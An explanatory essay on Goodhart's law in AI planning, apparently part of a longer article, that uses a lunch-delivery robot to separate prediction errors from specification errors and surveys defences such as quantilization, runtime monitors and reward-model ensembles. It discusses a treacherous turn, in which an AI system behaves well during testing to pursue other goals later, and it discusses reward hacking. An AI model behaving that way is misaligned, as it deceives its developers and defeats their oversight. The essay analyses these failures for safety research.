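In *Multiparty Dynamics*, Manheim attributes failures between agents to "models that do not fully account for other agent behavior", which would make adversarial Goodhart a prediction error in every case. That diagnosis fits the official who overlooked the cobra farms, but not the official with orders to collect skins, who had a complete model of the breeders.

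Manheim's list of failures includes both prediction errors and specification errors. An opponent may post false reviews, or discourage dissatisfied customers from posting honest ones, so that a system's world model is wrong about what people like. An opponent with access to the computer may instead rewrite the system's reward function. The system may then predict every outcome correctly while pursuing the opponent's goal. Its designers may have underestimated the opponent, but the system's own error is in its specification.

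The lunch robot's failures would also be classified the same way if an adversary had caused them. If a rival delivery firm had locked the courtyard gate on Monday instead of the porter, the robot would have made the same prediction error of 38 points. If the rival had secretly deleted a penalty for disturbing people, Tuesday's drive through the ceremony would still have been a specification error. "Adversarial" therefore identifies who caused the failure, and an engineer still has to find out which component failed. This fits Manheim and Garrabrant's account, in which the other agent works by producing regressional, extremal or causal effects.

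### Whether the category is too broad

The critic who wrote *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* originally thought the adversarial category was too broad to be useful, but later came to think it was good and needed to be subdivided. The critic also accepted that the mix of agent-based and statistical definitions is probably the best anyone can do.

One proposed subdivision of adversarial Goodhart covers incentives that are wrong locally, even if they favor the right outcome overall. Suppose a government taxes all of a person's income at 10 per cent if it is $100,000 or less and at 15 per cent if it is more. Someone who earns $100,000 keeps $90,000, while someone who earns $101,000 keeps only $85,850. Another subdivision covers corrupted information, as when executives whose bonuses depend on reported earnings inflate the reports. These categories are more useful than the label "adversarial"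 for working out what to repair.

The main reason to keep the broad category is that an adversary changes how well past accuracy predicts future accuracy. A spammer's search, like a planner's, can find rare errors that random checks miss. But once one variant of a message gets through the spam filter, the spammer can send it a million times. Most of the spam the filter receives may then be spam it misjudges, even though the filter has not changed.

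If an engineer corrects the error, the spammer will look for another message. An adversary can also wait until the regulator trusts the metric. In one of Manheim's models, the opponent selects the cases where the victim's metric is noisiest, so a correction based on past noise is too small.

Even highly skilled systems can be susceptible to this. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, argued that all machine learning systems of the time, including superhuman game-playing programs, were vulnerable to adversarial attack.

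### An adversary inside the system

The adversary can also be the system that the developers are selecting. *Goodhart Taxonomy* applies the adversarial variant to a treacherous turn, in which an AI system behaves well only until it has enough power to pursue a different goal. The developers' true goal is a system that does what people want forever, but their proxy is a system that does so in training, where it cannot take over. A system with a different goal has a reason to score well on this proxy, because doing so gives it the chance to pursue that goal later.

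Suppose such a system behaves well for 10 days of testing and badly for the next 90. Developers who want good behaviour on all 100 days, and expect it because of the test results, make a prediction error, because they get it on only 10. The training algorithm does not forecast later behaviour. It selects systems by their behaviour in the tests and correctly gives this one the top score, so its error is in the selection criterion.

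Prediction error is the more useful description for developers deciding whether to release the system, because they need to know what it will do once it has power. Garrabrant's proxy and goal use the same standard of good behaviour and differ only in the situations they cover. A more careful definition of what people want would not have exposed the system, because it would have met that definition during testing too.

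Garrabrant gives another example in which the objective is even clearer. A program can forecast by weighing every computable hypothesis about its data, giving simpler ones more weight. Some hypotheses might describe agents that predict well for a while to influence later forecasts. The goal is accurate prediction forever, and the proxy is accuracy so far.

More tests of the same kind may not correct the developers' forecast. Suppose 1 per cent of candidate systems are adversaries that pass every test, while half of the honest candidates fail through ordinary mistakes. About 2 per cent of the systems that pass are then adversaries. If the developers make the tests harder, so that only a tenth of the honest candidates pass, that share rises to about 9 per cent. This assumes that every adversary can pass the harder tests without revealing itself. If nine in ten adversaries also failed the harder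 tests, the share would be 1 per cent, the same as among all candidates.

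## Choosing a defence from the kind of error

An engineer who finds that a plan was worth less than its predicted score can collect better data for the world model, rewrite the specification, or make the planner search less. If the engineer can tell which kind of error occurred, that should narrow the choice.

Wang and colleagues recommend tracing a failure back to the first component that went wrong. They separate errors in the estimate of the current situation, the predicted dynamics, the objective, the planner's use of predictions that the data do not support, and execution or later updates. For example, a robot with an adequate model and objective can hit someone because its motors respond late. The outcome differs from the forecast, so this counts as a prediction error, but a better model would not prevent it.

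### Three diagnostic tests

The easiest test is to record each forecast before the robot leaves and compare it with what happens. On Monday the robot forecast a trip of 12 minutes, but the trip took 31. If the forecast is a probability, the comparison needs many trips. One failed delivery is consistent with a 0.9 chance of success, but if that chance were correct, ten failures in 20 deliveries would happen less than once in 100,000 times.

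The engineer should compare the outcomes as well as their scores. On Wednesday both scores were 76, even though the model had not predicted the ceremony. The test also covers only the plans that the robot carries out. If the map wrongly shows the tunnel as flooded, the robot never goes there and never discovers the mistake. A planner that leaves the tunnel off its list of routes can also choose badly, even if its forecasts and specification are perfect.

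To look for specification error, the engineer can accurately describe the outcome to the people whose goal it was and compare their judgement with U's score. The university disliked both Monday's late lunch and Tuesday's drive through the ceremony, but U had given the lunch a low score and the drive a high one, so only the judgement about Tuesday conflicts with U. The engineer can describe the predicted outcome too. The university would have approved of Wednesday's predicted trip across an empty courtyard, so the model's mistake also contributed to that failure.

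This test depends on a complete description and reliable judges. A report that lists times and distances will omit the ceremony, just as the specification did. Judges may approve of something because it looks right, like the robot hand that only seemed to grasp a ball. They may also want incompatible things. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) gives the example of a committee whose members have different goals, so there may be no coherent metric to find.

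An engineer with a trusted simulator can rerun the planner with the true dynamics in place of the world model, then with the true goal in place of the specification, and then with both replaced. The table applies this to the lunch robot. It adds a Thursday when the gate is open and a ceremony fills the courtyard, but the map wrongly shows the gate as locked. The courtyard is the wrong choice on all four days.

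| Day | No repair | True dynamics only | True goal only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Courtyard | Tunnel | Courtyard | Tunnel |
| Tuesday | Courtyard | Courtyard | Tunnel | Tunnel |
| Wednesday | Courtyard | Courtyard | Courtyard | Tunnel |
| Thursday | Tunnel | Courtyard | Tunnel | Tunnel |

On Thursday the two faults cancel out, so an engineer who corrects only the map will cause the harm. For the simulated robot that slid along the floor, either repair would have been enough. The engineer can swap components to see which repairs change the planner's choice, without having to decide how to divide the shortfall between the two errors.

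The test requires an accurate simulator and V. Accurate simulators are rare outside software, and nobody has written down V, so a slower or more expensive judge has to stand in for it. The test will miss any error that this judge shares with U. When the planner chooses again after a repair, it may also find a new flaw in the component that the engineer left alone, so a disappointing result does not prove that the repair was useless.

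Sorting a failure by variant can be harder. Suppose someone treats agreement as a sign of being right, and other people agree more often as that person gains power. One reader classified this case as adversarial, then causal, then regressional, then adversarial again. Another reader's example of the regressional variant was an email filter that keeps an inbox empty by deleting every message. By the definitions in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, this is causal, because the filter acts on the proxy. The diagnostic tests can be applied without settling the variant. The inbox's owner correctly predicted that it would be empty, but would object to an accurate account of the lost messages, so the fault is in the target.

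### Penalties for uncertainty and shorter horizons

If the error is in the forecasts, the engineer can steer the planner away from the least trustworthy ones. A common way to find them is to train several world models and measure how much their predictions differ. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes three existing methods. MOPO lowers the predicted reward where the models disagree. MOReL stops an imagined sequence of actions when the uncertainty passes a threshold. COMBO adjusts the estimated value of unfamiliar actions without measuring uncertainty explicitly.

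Suppose three models of the campus give the courtyard scores of 80, 76 and 66, and all three give the tunnel 70. The courtyard's average is 74, so an ordinary planner would choose it. The standard deviation of its scores is about 5.9, so a planner that subtracts one standard deviation values the courtyard at 68.1 and chooses the tunnel. But if all three models came from the same outdated survey, they would all show the gate as open, and the penalty would be zero. The penalty also discourages good routes that the robot has never tried.

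Shorter plans give prediction errors less time to build up, as the safe-horizon theorem shows. However, a planner that looks only five minutes ahead cannot compare a 12-minute journey with a 15-minute one without an estimate of the value of each position it could reach in five minutes, and that estimate can also be wrong.

A short horizon can also help against a faulty objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites work by Farquhar and colleagues in which language model agents learned only from near-term outcomes and an overseer's approval, which prevented multi-step reward hacking. Suppose an agent writes tests and then code to pass them. If the code's success doesn't affect how the agent is trained to write tests, the agent gains nothing by making the tests easy. The overseer still has to recognise a good test, so part of the specification now depends on the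 overseer's judgement.

### Worst-case planning

In worst-case planning, the planner chooses the plan whose lowest score across a set of world models is highest. Suppose the set contains one map with the courtyard gate open and one with it locked. The courtyard scores 76 with the gate open and 38 with it locked, while the tunnel scores 70 on both maps. The planner therefore takes the tunnel, which would have prevented Monday's failure.

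This protects the robot only if the set contains a map at least as unfavourable as reality. A larger set makes that more likely but reduces performance. If one map shows a flooded tunnel, the robot has to take the road for 60 points. If the set includes a map for every possible obstruction, the robot may have no reason to leave.

No set of world models protects against a faulty specification. Suppose a plan $\pi$ scores at least $c$ by U under every model in the set:

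$$J_T(\pi)\ge c\quad\text{for every }T\text{ in the set.}$$

If reality is in the set, the real outcome will also score at least $c$ by U, but this argument doesn't involve V. Suppose that on Tuesday every map shows the gate open, and the maps differ only on whether there is a ceremony. The crossing takes 12 minutes on all of them, so the courtyard's worst score is 76, which beats the tunnel. The robot drives between the chairs with a valid guarantee of 76 points. Adding a map with a locked gate would send it through the tunnel, which would happen to keep it away from the ceremony.

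Formal proofs have the same limitation. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model could list possible human reactions, so that the verifier has to check the specification against each one. If the specification omits a harm, such as a kettle left within a child's reach, this would not add it.

### The guarantee over many steps

Dalrymple and colleagues assume that the world model is right at each step with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, and multiply over $n$ steps to get a lower bound of $(1-\epsilon)^n$ on the probability that it is right at every step. With $\epsilon=0.001$, the bound falls to about 0.37 over 1,000 steps, so the policy could have up to a 63 per cent chance of violating its specification and still meet the guarantee. The actual chance may be far lower, because many errors in a model are harmless. A 99 per cent guarantee over the same 1,000 steps would require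 a model that is wrong only about once in 100,000 steps.

A monitor improves the bound if it catches errors in time and switches to a safe backup. If it catches nine errors in ten, the rate of undetected errors falls to 0.0001 per step, and the bound rises from 0.37 to about 0.90. Dalrymple and colleagues propose such monitors for self-driving cars. The monitor checks whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and the backup has to satisfy only a smaller core specification. Verifying the policy again every ten steps would not improve the bound by itself, since the bounds for 100 stretches of ten steps still multiply to 0.37.

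### Monitoring predictions at run time

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) presents a monitor that compares the state the world model predicted with the state it infers from the latest observation. The monitor uses recent discrepancies to set a radius around the next predicted state. It searches within that radius for the least safe state, and if that state is too dangerous, a safety policy takes over from the robot's normal one.

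They tested this on a simulated car that enters a slippery area and travels 1.5 times as fast as its world model expects. An existing method that relies on disagreement within an ensemble did not react, because the members made similar wrong predictions, and the car crashed. The new monitor tracks the discrepancy between predicted and observed states, which rose sharply as soon as the car entered the area, so it steered the car away from the obstacle. In a test on a real robot arm that throws a tomato into a bin, delayed camera images caused the world model to make wrong predictions, and the new monitor rescued twice as many failing throws as the best competing method.

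The monitor's statistical guarantee covers prediction errors, not crashes. With the settings for a simulated arm, the error exceeds the radius on no more than about 30 per cent of steps, plus an allowance that shrinks as the run gets longer. This holds in at least 95 per cent of runs, provided new runs resemble the calibration runs. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the method is reactive and may respond too late to a sudden first error. On Tuesday it would not have responded at all, because the robot's forecast was correct. The monitor learns what counts as a failure from labelled examples, so it can't detect a kind of harm that nobody labelled.

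### Repairing the world model with human judgements

Avoiding unreliable predictions limits what a planner can do, so Bhamidipaty and colleagues try to correct them. Their method, RENEW, shows a judge two possible transitions, such as two results of the same move in a maze, and asks which is more realistic. It then trains the world model on the answers using the same formula as reward-model training, with the logarithm of each transition's probability in place of the reward. This raises the probability the model gives to transitions the judge considers realistic. RENEW asks most of its questions about situations where the predictions of an ensemble of world models differ.

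The wording of the question affects which kind of error the answer can help correct. Suppose one imagined run reaches the end of a maze in seven steps, and another does so in three by passing through a wall. Someone asked which run is more realistic will reject the shorter one. If they are asked which run does the task better, they may choose it, and training on that answer can reinforce the exploitation and make the prediction error worse. A preference about task success would be useful for repairing a specification.

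Bhamidipaty and colleagues started with models trained on 500 transitions and gave them 1,600 labels. The table shows the percentage of transitions that each model then predicted correctly.

| Maze | Before the labels | Questions spread evenly | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

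After RENEW, the model would predict a whole seven-step route in the 10 × 10 maze correctly about 82 per cent of the time, up from 40 per cent, if its errors were scattered at random. But a planner searches for shortcuts through walls, so the 2.8 per cent of single-step predictions that are still wrong could cause trouble. The study measured the models' accuracy and uncertainty but did not test whether a planner could still exploit their errors.

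The labels came from a program that knew the true dynamics, so the results do not show how well the method works with human judges. Preferences also carry little information, and learning a model from scratch took about a million of them to match 1,000 observed transitions. Because RENEW relies on disagreement within an ensemble, it could miss an error that all the models share, like the slippery area.

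### Changing what the planner optimises

None of these methods repairs a faulty objective. As Wang and colleagues put it, "A calibrated predictor does not correct a misspecified cost."

One alternative is to make the planner uncertain about the objective. Suppose the robot on Tuesday assigns a 20 per cent probability to the university objecting to a drive through the ceremony, and an objection would lose it 50 points. The courtyard is then worth 76 − 10 = 66 points on average, so the robot chooses the tunnel, which is worth 70. If it can ask the university first, and asking loses it 1 point, it can do better. It takes the courtyard if the university doesn't object and the tunnel if it does, which averages 0.8 × 76 + 0.2 × 70 − 1 = 73.8 points.

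Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a formal version called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which a person and an AI share a reward function that only the person knows. The AI has to learn from the person to do well. Like Bayesian correction, this does not help if the AI gives the relevant objection zero probability. Dalrymple and colleagues add that most kinds of data, even in unlimited quantities, cannot identify a unique reward function.

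Designers can also plan for the worst case over a set of objectives. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) optimise against the worst utility function in a set in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, and note that robustness to changed dynamics does not provide robustness to a changed utility function. If the set contains penalties of 0 to 50 points for disturbing a crowd, the courtyard's worst score is 26 and the robot takes the tunnel. If the designers are unsure only about the time penalty, and consider 2 to 3 points per minute, the worst scores are 64 for the courtyard and 55 for the tunnel, so the robot drives through the ceremony again.

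An impact penalty subtracts points for changing the surroundings, so designers do not have to list every possible harm. If the robot loses 1 point for each person who has to move, and 30 people do, the courtyard's score falls to 46. But the planner calculates this penalty from its forecast. On Wednesday it predicted an empty courtyard, so the penalty would have been zero. Designers also have to decide which changes count, since delivering a lunch is itself a change. Similarly, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) say in *Correlated Proxies* that safety constraints merely shift the difficulty from designing a reward function to choosing constraints and weights.

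Dalrymple and colleagues require safety specifications to be bounded, so that a system can satisfy them completely and then has no reason to optimise further. If the lunch robot got full marks for any delivery within 20 minutes, all three routes would tie, and it would have no reason to prefer or avoid the courtyard. A planner may still have reason to optimise when outcomes are uncertain, because it can always try to raise its chance of success from 99 to 99.9 per cent.

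Finally, people can revise the specification as they discover its faults. Manheim recommends imagining how people could game a metric before introducing it, then reviewing how they behave at set times. Imagining a graduation day might have revealed the missing penalty for disturbing crowds, and regular reviews would at least have limited the number of ceremonies the robot disrupted. Revision works only if people notice the harm in time and the system doesn't resist correction.

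### Quantilization

Some defences limit the damage from either kind of error, so an engineer can use them before making a diagnosis. One is quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed. It starts from a base distribution of actions that people trust, such as the routes that human couriers usually take. The planner ranks these actions by predicted score, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the distribution and picks from it at random. Apart from ties at the cut-off, which the definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) handles explicitly, an action with base probability $P(a)$ has the new probability

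$$Q(a)=\begin{cases}P(a)/q & \text{if }a\text{ is in the top fraction }q,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A quantilizer makes no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. If couriers cause serious harm on one trip in 10,000, a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ will cause it on at most one in 1,000. This limit holds whether the harmful route got its high score from a bad map or a bad scoring rule. Demski and Garrabrant compare the method to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, which is very likely safe even though nobody has inspected every apple.

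Quantilizing also requires a trusted distribution, and it is unclear where one would come from. Routes that are safe for a courier on foot, for example, may not be safe for a robot. The bound also weakens quickly if the planner quantilizes each step separately. Over ten steps with $q=0.1$, a harmful sequence could become ten billion times as likely as under the trusted distribution, so the planner should quantilize over whole plans instead.

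*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues that weaker optimisation would sacrifice too much performance to be worthwhile as a safety measure. If predicted scores follow a bell curve, the top tenth average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 1,000 averages 3.24. The loss matters only to the extent that the higher scores reflect real performance, and an engineer who has not yet diagnosed the error does not know how far they do.

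### Staying close to known behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues analyse a related defence that penalises a policy for moving away from a base policy. They define a proxy reward as one that correlates with the true reward in the situations and actions the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimising this proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy does.

They prove that the proxy reward minus a suitable penalty gives a lower limit on the improvement in true reward. To see why, measure both rewards in standard deviations from the base policy's average, and let $r$ be their correlation. The proxy $\tilde R$ is then a mixture of the true reward $R$ and a leftover part $Z$, which has variance 1 and no correlation with $R$ under the base policy:

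$$\tilde R=rR+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z.$$

A new policy could raise the proxy by raising only $Z$. The size of this effect depends on how much the policy changes what happens. For each combination of state and action, take the ratio of its frequency under the new policy to its frequency under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, is the average squared difference between this ratio and 1, weighted by the base policy's frequencies. The average of $Z$ under the new policy can be at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so

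$$E_{\text{new}}[R]\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\Big(E_{\text{new}}[\tilde R]-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

This formula also shows how selective a quantilizer can safely be. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy follows a bell curve. Selecting from the top fifth raises the proxy by 1.4 with a $\chi^2$ of 4, which guarantees an improvement of at least (1.4 − 0.6 × 2)/0.8 = 0.25 in the true reward. Selecting from the top tenth raises the proxy by 1.75, but $\chi^2$ rises to 9 and the lower limit on the true reward's improvement falls just below zero, so the correlation alone no longer guarantees any improvement. The true reward would probably still improve, by about 1.4 if both rewards were jointly normal.

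Developers of language models usually penalise the KL divergence between the action probabilities of the trained policy and the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising the $\chi^2$ divergence between the distributions of states and actions that the two policies reach. Including states matters because one unusual turn changes a robot's actions very little but can lead it to a courtyard that the base policy never enters. The $\chi^2$ divergence also increases more than KL when a policy makes a very rare outcome less rare. Raising the probability of an enormous reward from one in a billion to 1 per cent produces a KL divergence of only about 0.15 but a $\chi^2$ divergence of about 100,000. This is why a KL penalty can fail under heavy tails.

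They tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and training from human feedback. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was shorter commutes. Higher speeds went with shorter commutes under ordinary human driving, but optimising speed made commutes worse than under the base policy. In every setting, penalising changes in the states and actions reached gave a better true reward than optimising the proxy alone. Penalising changes in action probabilities was difficult to tune in some settings, because a penalty strong enough to prevent hacking also prevented much improvement. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* instead limits optimisation with an early-stopping rule that provably halts it before the true reward begins to fall.

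In the experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, only the reward was wrong. A planner with a faulty world model could also mispredict which states it will reach, and so enter unfamiliar states while calculating that it will stay near familiar ones. Quantilizing over a list of whole plans avoids this problem because it relies on how often people chose each plan, which doesn't require predicting where the plan leads.

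### Whether uncertainty reveals a bad specification

A planner could also use measured uncertainty to decide which rewards not to trust. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces the weight of a reward where several value estimates disagree or where annotators give different scores. In a grid with misleading rewards, this cut an agent's visits to traps by 93.6 per cent, from about 4,290 to 274. Measuring the uncertainty was not enough by itself. In a separate comparison, the ordinary agent hit traps 16.2 times, an agent that measured both kinds of uncertainty but still optimised the raw reward hit them 13.5 times, and an agent using the full method hit them about zero times.

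The method explicitly assumes that the expected size of the reward's error is at most some increasing function of the two uncertainties. This assumption can fail in Tuesday's delivery if none of the annotators thought about ceremonies. They would all give the courtyard trip 76 points, so their disagreement would be zero, but the specification error would still be more than 6 points. Annotators may also disagree about something harmless, such as whether lunch should arrive at noon or ten past, and the method would then discount a good reward.

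Singha simulated the annotators, so the experiment cannot show whether real people disagree most where the reward is most wrong. The assumption that disagreement is highest where the error is largest is more plausible for prediction errors caused by a lack of data, because models trained on little data often extrapolate differently from one another. Even for these errors, the ensemble in the slippery-car experiment made wrong predictions with high confidence.

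### Judges that share an error

The same problem affects ensembles of reward models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced over-optimisation, especially when the members differed in their pretraining, the long first stage of training, and not only in their fine-tuning. But some reward hacking remained because every member made similar mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result for a language model that learned to solve school mathematics problems. The reward rose more smoothly with several evaluators than with one, but after long training it kept rising while the model's answers became less accurate.

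*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* shows how much a shared error limits the benefit. If $J$ judges each have an error variance of $\sigma^2$ and their errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the error of their average score has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right).$$

With a correlation of 0.5, ten judges reduce the variance only to $0.55\sigma^2$, about as much as 1.8 independent judges would. An unlimited number would only match two independent judges. When a system picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers, the paper's bound on the average overestimate is 3.7 standard deviations for one judge, 2.8 for ten and 2.6 for an unlimited number.

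Disagreement between the judges reveals only the errors they do not share. If ten judges all overrate confident answers by 2 points, they give the same scores as they would if those answers really were 2 points better. No analysis of the scores can tell these cases apart, so someone has to check some of the answers in another way.

That outside check can also be noisy. If it underrates an answer, all ten judges will seem to have overrated it, and the check's mistake will look like an error the judges share. The paper solves this by using two checks with independent errors, such as an exact verifier and a separate judge. An engineer can then measure the judges' errors against each check and compare the results. The errors of the two checks cancel out on average, while any error the judges share remains.

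### Remedies by variant and by error

*Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends different remedies for each variant, and most of them leave open which component an engineer should repair:

| Variant | Garrabrant's remedies | What the engineer still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Use a more closely correlated proxy, or estimate the result with a second, independent one | Whether to improve the forecasts or the scoring |
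| Causal | Select among existing cases, or check that the proxy causes the goal before acting on it | Whether to correct the agent's beliefs or its instructions |
| Extremal | Use quantilization or regularisation (a penalty for extreme or complex solutions) | What to repair before letting the planner search harder |
| Adversarial | Keep the proxy secret, or optimise a very simple proxy very hard | Whether the adversary exploited the world model or the specification |

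For the regressional variant, a second estimate of how good a lunch timetable is must come from another trial day if the forecast is noisy, and from another member of staff if the scoring is. For the causal variant, checking that the proxy causes the goal helps an agent trying to provide good lunches, but not one instructed to raise the ratings. Causal corrections to reward models likewise leave the developer to decide whether to predict the judges' preferences more accurately or depart from them.

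The variant is a better guide than the kind of error to how hard to optimise. *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends stopping before the proxy becomes too extreme for the extremal variant, but tentatively suggests optimising harder for the adversarial variant. For example, a complicated search for a way to reach Mars might return a plan that involves building a superintelligence, which gets people to Mars but also kills them. If the search looks only for the fastest way to get there, it may pick a simpler plan instead. Garrabrant stresses that optimising only for speed is not a good plan, since the fastest journey may involve acceleration that no human could survive.

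Keeping a metric secret can stop people from gaming it, though Garrabrant doubts that this would work against a superintelligent adversary. Manheim notes that secrecy also undermines trust and the perception of fairness. And if the specification is wrong, people who cannot see the metric cannot point out what it omits.

An engineer can repair a faulty forecast using observations and experiments, but repairing a faulty objective requires judgements from the people it is supposed to serve. Knowing the variant helps the engineer decide whether to select or intervene, whether a proxy's past accuracy is still a good guide, and when to test again. According to Demski and Garrabrant, the variants tend to appear in the order regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial as optimisation gets stronger. A lunch robot with a corrected map and a new crowd penalty may therefore do well when it compares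 three routes, but the engineer should repeat the tests before letting it search through a million.
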